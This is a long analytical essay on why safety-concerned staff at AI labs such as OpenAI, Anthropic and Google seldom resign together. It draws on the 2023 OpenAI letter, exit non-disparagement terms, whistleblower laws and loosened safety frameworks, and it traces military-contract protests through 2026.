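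The clearest evidence of loyalty comes from the first day, when Brockman, Pachocki and two other researchers resigned within hours, before Microsoft had announced any jobs. On Monday, according to The Guardian, employees posted the same sentence on social media one after another: "OpenAI is nothing without its people." The slogan is about colleagues and doesn't mention Altman, which may be deliberate. Murati signed even though she thought Altman created chaos and was sometimes deceptive. For some signers, then, loyalty to the group mattered more than admiration for Altman.

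The board's silence is also well documented. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Nadella, whose company had billions of dollars at stake, couldn't get a clear answer from them and suspected jealousy or miscommunication. The directors had a 52-page memo and didn't share it with the staff. Explaining their decision might have won over some employees, but it may not have been enough. Much of the information in the memo had come from Murati, and she still wanted Altman to remain chief executive. The evidence was also weaker than it looked, since Sutskever had never spoken to several of the people he named. He later said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

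Fear that the company would collapse has the most direct support, because two signers testified to it. Murati said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever gave almost the same reason for changing sides. Their testimony came two and a half years later, which is long enough for people to revise their accounts of their motives, and wanting to save the company sounds better than wanting to protect one's shares. But Noam Brown, a research scientist, made the same point on the Monday itself, when he posted that unless Altman and Brockman returned there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

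Each new signature made OpenAI's collapse more likely if the board refused the letter's demands, which gave the next person a better reason to sign. Someone who thought the board was right on Friday could reasonably have signed on Monday, because by then the choice was between Altman's return and the company's collapse. Sutskever seems to have reasoned this way.

There is less evidence of pressure from colleagues. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. She had lost her board seat because of those employees, so she had a motive to believe they hadn't signed freely, but she had also heard executives complain about him. The letter went from 505 names to 747 in a day, which could mean that holdouts felt exposed or only that people read it at different times. Anyone who signed reluctantly has had little reason to say so since.

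Fear of collapse is the best documented of these motives, and money applied most widely. The two are hard to separate because the company's collapse would have made the shares worthless. None of the five motives has anything to do with how dangerous a signer thought AI was.

### What made it easy, and what a safety protest would lack

The letter shows that staff at a frontier lab can coordinate, since 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a threat to resign in about a day. Five conditions made that possible: a single demand, a single deadline, a list of names that colleagues could see, a guaranteed new employer, and a financial reason to sign. A safety protest could have the list of names and might manage the demand and the deadline, but it would probably lack the guaranteed employer and almost certainly lack the financial reason.

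The letter's demands amounted to reversing Friday's decision to fire Sam Altman. Everyone understood what that meant and could tell whether the board had done it, and employees could support it whether they feared AI or thought the fear absurd. People who are worried about safety want various things, such as a delayed release, more staff for safety research, outside inspection or an end to training larger models. A group could pick one of these, but it would lose the people who thought that choice pointless or excessive.

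"Imminently" was a vague deadline, but staff had other reasons to act quickly. Altman had a new job, Shear had started work, and every day of delay made the old company harder to restore. Worries about safety tend to build up over months, and people seldom have to decide by a particular day. A clear breach of a published red line could create such a deadline, but it would probably be easier to dispute than the dismissal of a chief executive.

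The letter was safe to sign because of who else had signed it. An employee who saw the names of the chief technology officer, the chief operating officer and a board member had little reason to expect punishment from managers, and may have worried more about not being on the list. A safety protest would normally be aimed at those managers, and a visible list of names would help them identify the ringleaders. Keeping the names secret, as in the pledge proposal, would at least delay that.

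Microsoft's offer covered every OpenAI employee. It would have given those on work visas a new sponsor and let staff keep working together. Researchers who resign over safety are unlikely to get such an offer. If they object to the pace of the whole industry, moving together to a rival lab to train models would defeat the purpose of resigning. Microsoft made its offer to protect its investment and its supply of models, and a company would need a similar commercial reason to make one to safety protesters.

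The financial interest would be the hardest to replace in a safety protest. In 2023 a successful threat protected the signers' shares and the pending sale. A successful safety protest would probably delay products and reduce revenue, at least for a while, and so make the shares less valuable. Signers would risk losing their unvested shares if the company refused their demands and they had to resign, and their shares could lose some value even if the company agreed.

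## Safety staff leave OpenAI one at a time, 2024

In the months after almost everyone at OpenAI signed the letter that brought back Sam Altman, the staff who worked on the long-term dangers of AI began to resign separately. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of the company's governance team. He said that by August 2024 only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said, and he thought people were "individually giving up".

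Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he gave these numbers, and he said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous debate about the risks was crucial, but gave no numbers.

### Who left, and why

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. He wrote on an online forum that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He had doubts before the fight over Altman's dismissal, but he told Goldman that the removal of three safety-minded directors had "sealed the deal". He regretted not leaving sooner.

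William Saunders, who had been on the technical staff for three years, had also left by mid-May. That September he told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He testified that the company had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of testing them rigorously, and that for long periods its security was so weak that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen its most advanced models (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

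The best-known departures came on Tuesday 14 May, when Ilya Sutskever announced that he was leaving and news emerged that Jan Leike, who led the same team, was going too. They gave nearly opposite reasons, which made their departures look less like a coordinated exit. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. On the Friday, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his disagreement with the leadership about the company's priorities had reached a breaking point, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Sutskever may only have been polite, since his later testimony shows that he still thought badly of Altman's conduct.

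Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on the same Tuesday. She later wrote that she had decided independently and resigned a few hours before hearing about Sutskever and Leike, though she shared their concerns. Resigning on the same day is therefore not proof that people agreed to leave together.

The departures continued through the summer and autumn. John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic in August after almost nine years, according to Fortune (2024). He said he wanted to focus on alignment and was not leaving over a lack of support for that research at OpenAI. In late September, Mira Murati, research chief Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, another research leader, left on the same day, Business Insider reported. Altman told staff that the three had decided independently. Zoph then joined Murati's start-up. None of the three publicly gave safety as their reason for leaving.

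Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, resigned in October, and OpenAI broke up his team. He said he wanted to be more independent and freer to publish. Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler, who had all worked on safety or policy, left before the end of the year.

People who followed these departures closely disagree about how many were protests. One observer counted about six people who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced they were leaving. Another thought that only one or two had quit to protest against its safety policies, and that the rest had expected to be more effective elsewhere. A former employee who joined the argument said that distrust of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant factor in their own decision to leave, but bad safety policies had not. If the policies had been the reason, the former employee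 added, it would have made sense to find out exactly what the company's security measures were and object to specific ones before leaving.

Distrust is hard to turn into a joint demand. A company can agree to a group's request for more computing power or a later release date. But if the group thinks the chief executive is untrustworthy, only a new one would resolve their complaint, and OpenAI's staff had just threatened to resign to keep their chief executive.

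### The Superalignment team

The Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, had the clearest shared grievance. OpenAI created it in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined, and publicly promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means access to the specialised chips that researchers need to train and study models.

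*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, based on six people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to that share. Its compute came from an ordinary budget that the company reassessed each quarter. When the team asked for more between reviews, senior managers routinely refused, and McGrew usually delivered the answer. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but had to drop more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, put the actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Leike reportedly complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

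Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source disagreed and said the shortage had been as bad from the start. If that person is right, the team was losing these arguments even when its leader sat on the board.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, which relied more on rigorously testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about controlling future ones. In May the company set up a safety and security committee, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board.

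The 25 did not resign together, even though within about a week they had lost their leaders, their project and the resources OpenAI had promised them. They were few enough to discuss resigning privately, as Anthropic's founders had done. Hiring can't have diluted their concern, because studying the danger was their job.

Part of the reason is that the promise was too vague for anyone to prove the company had broken it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether 20% meant a fifth every year, 5% a year for four years, or a token amount for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise as late as 2027. The company also refused the team's requests one at a time, and no single refusal was an obvious moment to resign. This supports the explanation that vague red lines keep people from leaving together, but the team's dissolution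 was a clear event and didn't lead to a joint resignation either.

The team's leaders also did nothing publicly to organise a joint resignation. In 2020, by contrast, the Amodeis had gathered colleagues for a new company before they left. Sutskever had stopped working at OpenAI after November 2023, and he expressed confidence in it in his farewell. Leike ended his critical posts by telling OpenAI's remaining employees that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them.

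Giving the researchers other jobs probably mattered too. If OpenAI had dismissed them as a team, they would have had to find new work and could have looked for it together. Instead, each had another post at the company, and according to Kokotajlo some joined teams where they could continue similar projects. Each could decide separately whether the new post was tolerable, and their answers would differ. OpenAI did the same with a mission alignment team, which Altman announced in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company later moved all seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist.

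Anyone on the Superalignment team who did want to resign and say why had another problem, which was the paperwork.

### What a leaver had to sign

When they joined, OpenAI employees promised to keep the company's secrets, as staff at most technology companies do. When they left, they usually got a second set of documents, which for several years had the following terms.

- A separation letter told the leaver to sign a release of legal claims against OpenAI within 60 days or lose any vested shares, which the company called units. In at least two cases the company's agreement expired after only seven days.
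- By signing, the leaver accepted a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticism of the company. It lasted for life. The leaver also promised not to reveal that the clause existed.
- Anyone who signed and then criticised OpenAI risked losing the vested shares. So did anyone who refused to sign.

The threat to take back vested shares made the arrangement unusual, because employees have already earned those shares as pay. Business Insider, citing the news site Vox, quoted a California employment lawyer who called the threat "egregious and unusual".

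OpenAI pressed departing employees who hesitated to sign. When one asked for an extra week to review the agreement, a representative said the company needed a signature within seven days. Another was told that not signing could affect their equity. A third refused the first version and hired a lawyer. The company then stopped threatening to cancel his shares but told him he couldn't take part in future tender offers, which would have left him with shares he might never be able to sell.

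Kokotajlo refused to sign. In a discussion started by the forum user simeon_c, he wrote that he had taken on no new obligations when he left but was still bound by those he had accepted on joining. He found it hard to value the equity he was giving up but thought it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise the company, although he didn't yet know what he would say, and he wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it. Others in the discussion suggested that donors should reimburse him. One thought the money would do more good in a legal challenge, because a court victory would protect everyone who left, not only Kokotajlo.

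Vox made the terms public on Friday 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his criticisms. Most people who knew about the agreement had promised not to mention it, but Kokotajlo had refused, so he was one of the few who could speak. On Saturday, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". The following Wednesday, Vox published company documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, and those papers gave OpenAI wide power to cancel a former employee's shares or keep that person out of a sale. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, because a chief executive may sign long legal papers without reading them closely. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed restrictive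 exit documents too. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

OpenAI then gave up most of the terms. It said it would never take away vested equity, would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers, and would release former employees from the clauses they had signed unless those clauses were mutual. According to a later comment in simeon_c's discussion, Kokotajlo got his units back. OpenAI made no firm promise about tender offers, saying only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it didn't expect this to change. Ordinary confidentiality obligations stayed in force. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that he was still stressed about his vested shares, which he couldn't yet sell.

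### Anthropic's own clauses

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too, which surprised some of its supporters. In mid-2024, Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it and never to mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had decided this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

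McCandlish also said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. At least one former employee replied that theirs had explicitly required secrecy, and that Anthropic had now released them from the whole agreement. Another had left in June 2023 without receiving such an offer, so the practice wasn't universal. A start-up founder pointed out that both clauses appeared in the severance templates that investors and law firms had given him, which makes careless copying a plausible explanation. It also means that Anthropic's lawyers were treating departing staff as an ordinary employer would, three years after the founders had left OpenAI to do things differently.

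The stakes at Anthropic were much lower, because someone who refused to sign lost a severance payment but kept the shares they had already earned. Severance also normally goes to people a company dismisses or lays off, so a researcher who resigned over safety might never have seen the clause. It can have done little to stop Anthropic staff from leaving together.

### The Right to Warn letter

Two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its terms, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Three well-known researchers outside the labs, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signers argued that the companies know things about the risks that they have little duty to share, and that staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked every lab to accept four principles:

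1. It will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or retaliate by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

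Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked there. Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, listed Anthropic among the signers' employers, but it appears in the signatures only as a former employer of Neel Nanda. Nanda was by then at Google DeepMind, and was the only person to sign by name while employed at a lab.

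The letter shows that people worried about safety could act together when they only had to sign something. It contained no threat to resign, and the eight signers who had already left could not have made one. Four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously even though the company had already promised to stop using equity to silence people, so they either doubted the promise or feared something else, such as losing their jobs or their managers' goodwill. The signers were now complaining about OpenAI's managers, many of whom had signed the November 2023 letter themselves.

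That summer Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Altman about the non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic already had an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee explained in Habryka's discussion that reports went through an outside platform to the executive responsible for the policy, or to the board if the reporter didn't trust that person. Daniela Amodei handled reports to the board, which another participant thought would be awkward for anyone with a complaint about her brother. The employee agreed and offered to suggest a different director. He also admitted that the company could do little to hide a reporter's identity when only one person could have known the facts.

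### Whistleblower law by 2026

The signers had complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. California's SB 1047 would have, among other provisions, protected lab employees who reported serious risks. Kokotajlo and Saunders supported it and told its sponsor, Scott Wiener, that OpenAI's objections "do not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

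SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, became law a year later and took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees, or silencing them by contract, when they report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

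This meets a good part of the second demand in the Right to Warn letter and very little of the fourth. It protects staff whose work is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. It would not cover a capabilities researcher who resigned and explained why to a newspaper. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect AI staff across the country, and the European Union's whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. All these measures are meant to help people report a danger, mostly while staying in their jobs, and none of them pays anyone's salary after a walkout.

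### How far the secrecy terms explain it

OpenAI's exit terms could have hindered coordination in two ways. A dozen people who resigned and publicly gave a shared reason would each have risked their vested shares. And if Saunders and others had signed and stayed silent, their remaining colleagues would have known that they had left but not why, and might have underestimated how many others shared their own concerns. The second effect is probably more serious, because a hesitant employee needs to know that others would leave too.

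But the clauses applied only after someone left. They did nothing to stop members of the Superalignment team from talking to one another beforehand, and all of them already knew about the compute. According to a participant in Habryka's discussion, current OpenAI employees wouldn't have known about the exit agreement until they resigned. That can't be true of everyone, since some of Kahn's sources said they feared losing vested equity if the company identified them, but anyone who hadn't heard of the term can't have been deterred by it. A group would also have been in a stronger position than Kokotajlo was. OpenAI reversed its policy within a week of bad publicity about one man's refusal, and 25 simultaneous refusals would have made the policy even harder to defend.

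The order of events is the better evidence. Kokotajlo's numbers imply that about 14 people left. By mid-May, observers had listed seven safety-minded people who had resigned or been pushed out since the November crisis, and Goldman named eight more who left after Sutskever and Leike. The two lists don't cover exactly the same kind of staff, but they suggest that about half of the departures came after the terms had begun to collapse. Those people also left one at a time, as did Brundage, Ngo and the others that autumn.

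Dropping the clauses seems to have made it easier to speak. Brundage went on to criticise OpenAI in public, and Saunders testified to the Senate about its security. If secrecy had been the main obstacle to leaving together, some group ought to have left in the months after OpenAI dropped the clauses, but no such group is known. The test is imperfect, because by June OpenAI had already broken up the team with the strongest grievance, and some of the people most willing to leave had left. The confidentiality rules also remained, and former staff still depended on the company for a chance to sell their shares.

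## Red lines tested in 2025–26

Labs write their safety frameworks in detail and in advance, so the frameworks look much firmer than OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team. If worried staff rarely leave together because labs' promises are vague, the weakening of a framework should have been more likely to prompt a joint exit. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their frameworks in 2025–26. Over the same period, the Pentagon pressed the labs to accept military uses of their models, and staff had much clearer red lines to defend there.

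### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matches capability thresholds with levels of protection called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that may have reached it needs ASL-3 protections, which include filters against misuse and enough security to stop criminal gangs from stealing the model.

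Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to keep them safe. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, explicitly promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model still in training proved as capable as one that needed that level of security.

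Anthropic had several ways to avoid meeting the full standard. It could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance, and it expected to need anything stronger only rarely. A footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard. The board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

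Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It keeps the promise to delay in only two situations, and only for a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its serious competitors can already make that argument, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. The company also lists safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do. It recommends more ambitious ones to the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

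Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Individual researchers give the same replaceability argument for keeping their jobs. An employee who accepts it for themselves will find it hard to reject when their employer uses it.

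Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, led the rewrite. In his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and that he didn't expect any frontier lab to slow down much because of such a policy. He accepted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and held the company responsible for that impression.

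Some people who had taken the promise literally were angry. One critic who replied to Karnofsky recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another called the change a broken promise on which many people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

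If people had decided to join Anthropic because it promised to pause when necessary, some of them should have left when it withdrew the promise. Nobody is publicly known to have done so. Jacob Coxon resigned more than six months later, but Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports a much broader reason, that AI could end humanity.

This is weak evidence, since most people who leave a job never publish their reasons. Staff who disliked the change may have seen no clear breach to act on, or most staff may have agreed with it. Karnofsky thought a common reaction was reluctant acceptance. One person who replied to him went further, calling the old emphasis on unilateral promises a bad approach and the new policy a great one.

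### Why a threshold gives staff no date

A published threshold solves the problem of timing only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, and Anthropic couldn't. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biological weapons as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models exist before they finish.

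Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough to persuade governments. A group of researchers who had agreed to resign when the models became dangerous could have spent those nine months disagreeing about whether the models were dangerous yet.

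The threshold for AI that can do AI research was no easier to apply. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's researchers work with the models every day and could easily reach different conclusions.

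The company also bears the consequences of whatever it decides. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the next level of security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He felt that this was distorting the company's assessment of risk, which is one reason he wanted to drop the requirement. Employees can suspect that such pressure has biased a finding, but it's hard for them to show it. Under the old policy, most staff received only summaries of the reports behind each decision.

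In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant danger, and to show the unredacted text to staff with ordinary clearance. Many employees will therefore read the same assessment at about the same time. That might help them act together more than a numbered threshold did, although the chief executive still has to approve what they read.

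A lab can breach its written policy in trivial ways, or make a serious change to it without a breach. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not followed the letter of its policy in a few places, including one set of evaluations that it finished three days late, which would be an odd reason to resign. Version 3.0 removed the policy's central promise, but this broke no rule because the board had the power to amend the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was in its fifth version of the year by 8 July. In one revision the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this is not a commitment that employees can hold it to. A researcher whose red line was "when Anthropic breaks its policy" would have had to specify which version, which lends some support to the advice that people should state their own red lines before they join a lab.

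OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. In April 2025 the company added a clause about rivals. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions are sensible, but a worried employee would have to judge whether they had been met from evidence that is mostly about another company.

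On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the framework's most serious level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Given suitable tools, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended targets with little human direction. OpenAI released it on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

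Under the framework, a model that reaches Critical needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its safeguards, and it had kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. It could therefore cross its own most serious threshold and still comply with its framework, even though the dates look damning. Anyone who had planned to leave when a model reached Critical would have had three possible dates, and on each the dispute would have been about whether the safeguards were good enough, a technical question on which colleagues who share the same fears can easily differ. Neither the rivals clause nor the Critical finding is known to have led to a joint resignation.

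### Weapons and surveillance

Employees can recognise a red line more easily in military work, because the company either signs a contract or doesn't. The model for later protests was the one against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, drew attention to the contract in an internal blog post. According to Noam Scheiber and Kate Conger's *The Great Google Revolt* (2020), an article in the New York Times Magazine, many engineers feared that the technology would single out targets for killing. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, thought that if the company could do such work without internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line".

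IBTimes UK reported in *'Incredibly Ashamed'* that roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition and several resigned. Google abandoned the project. The signers were about one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 staff its parent company had at the time. Later that year Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons. DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

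Employees soon had reason to ask how much these statements meant. In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts. The letter became public three months later, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons from its principles. The deletion was unmistakable and happened on a specific date, but it didn't require anyone to build a weapon, so an employee who objected could reasonably wait to see what the company did next.

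In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without conditions, because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon then ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using the company's products within six months and labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court. It kept this simple promise about weapons, despite serious penalties, in the same month that it gave up a complicated one about pausing. Its staff had no reason to leave over the Pentagon dispute, and the refusal may have made it easier for some who disliked version 3.0 to forgive the company.

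Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter supporting limits like Anthropic's. The letter showed hesitant staff that people at a rival lab agreed with them, but it didn't commit anyone to do anything if their employers went ahead without such limits.

OpenAI went ahead with a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's refusal. On Saturday 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, announced that she was resigning over the contract, according to AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). Landymore's *Top OpenAI Executive Quits in Protest* quotes her complaint that OpenAI had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined". After criticism of the deal, Altman said the company would amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of "US persons and nationals". The critics thus got part of what they wanted, though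 it's impossible to say how much staff contributed.

Google faced the next test in April 2026, when more than 600 employees urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a contract for classified work. Around 20 directors and vice presidents signed their letter openly. The employees wrote that the only way to keep Google from becoming associated with serious harm was "to reject any classified workloads". This is about as clear as a red line can be, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of risk and the company couldn't partly comply. Google signed the contract. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that it lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Kent Walker, a senior executive, defended the contract on 28 April.

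Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in Britain, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she said. She spoke on the record as a current employee. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, resigned.

Turner had tried almost everything else before he quit. His campaign started in January, after Department of Homeland Security officers shot two people dead and he objected to Google selling the department cloud services. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes how it grew into an attempt to stop the Pentagon deal. Turner wrote 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight proposals, which a leading expert on military law praised, and sent them to Hassabis. Hassabis referred him to two policy staff, but nothing had come of it by the time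 Google signed. Turner wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign and had largely ignored his warnings that it would.

Turner was also angry with the people who had made the 2018 pledge. He thought their only honest options were to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit, and he accused them of staying and keeping silent instead. They could answer that a contract allowing any lawful use doesn't commit Google to helping build an autonomous weapon. The work is also classified, so most employees will never know whether Google's models have contributed to one. Turner said that Google had admitted it couldn't veto how the Pentagon used its models. The company's own leaders had made the pledge in plain words, but it still left a gap between permitting something and doing it.

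René Mayrhofer, Google's director for Android platform security, left a few weeks later. In a farewell note dated 18 May, which Business Insider obtained (*A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026), he called his resignation "unavoidable" after the Pentagon agreement. He also accused Google's managers of quietly abandoning their climate goals because of the energy AI models use. The contract seems to have been the worst of several disappointments for him.

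### Signatures against exits

| Dispute | Staff signatures | Known exits over it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | Several | Google dropped the project |
| OpenAI, rivals clause, 2025 | None known | None known | Clause adopted |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | None known | None known | Promise to pause narrowed |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract, February 2026 | Joint letter with Google staff | Caitlin Kalinowski | Contract kept, with a promised amendment |
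| Google, classified contract, April 2026 | More than 600 | Alex Turner and René Mayrhofer | Contract signed |

All the known resignations were over military work, which gives the red-line explanation some support. People who had stayed after a policy was rewritten resigned over a signed contract. But even this clearer red line led to far more signatures than resignations, with about 300 signatures at Google in 2026 for each resignation that became public. Some people probably left quietly, but a few unreported resignations wouldn't explain so large a difference.

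Military contracts differ from safety frameworks in more than clarity, which complicates the comparison. Thousands of people object to helping an army choose targets without having a view on whether AI might escape human control, so a protest over weapons can draw support from the whole company. A contract also concerns what the customer may do now, whereas a framework mostly concerns models that don't exist yet. Finally, Google is publicly traded, so its staff can sell their vested shares on any trading day. That makes leaving cheaper for Turner and Mayrhofer than for a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, though Kalinowski left OpenAI anyway.

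The low number of exits in 2018 doesn't prove much, because Google gave in and most of the signers never had to decide whether to leave. In 2026 Google rejected the signers' demands, so they did have to decide, and almost all of them seem to have stayed. By then several competitors had accepted similar terms, so resigning was unlikely to keep AI from the Pentagon, and Google's managers had seen Anthropic punished for refusing. Staff who wanted to object mostly kept writing letters, as they did in July 2026 to ask for slower development.

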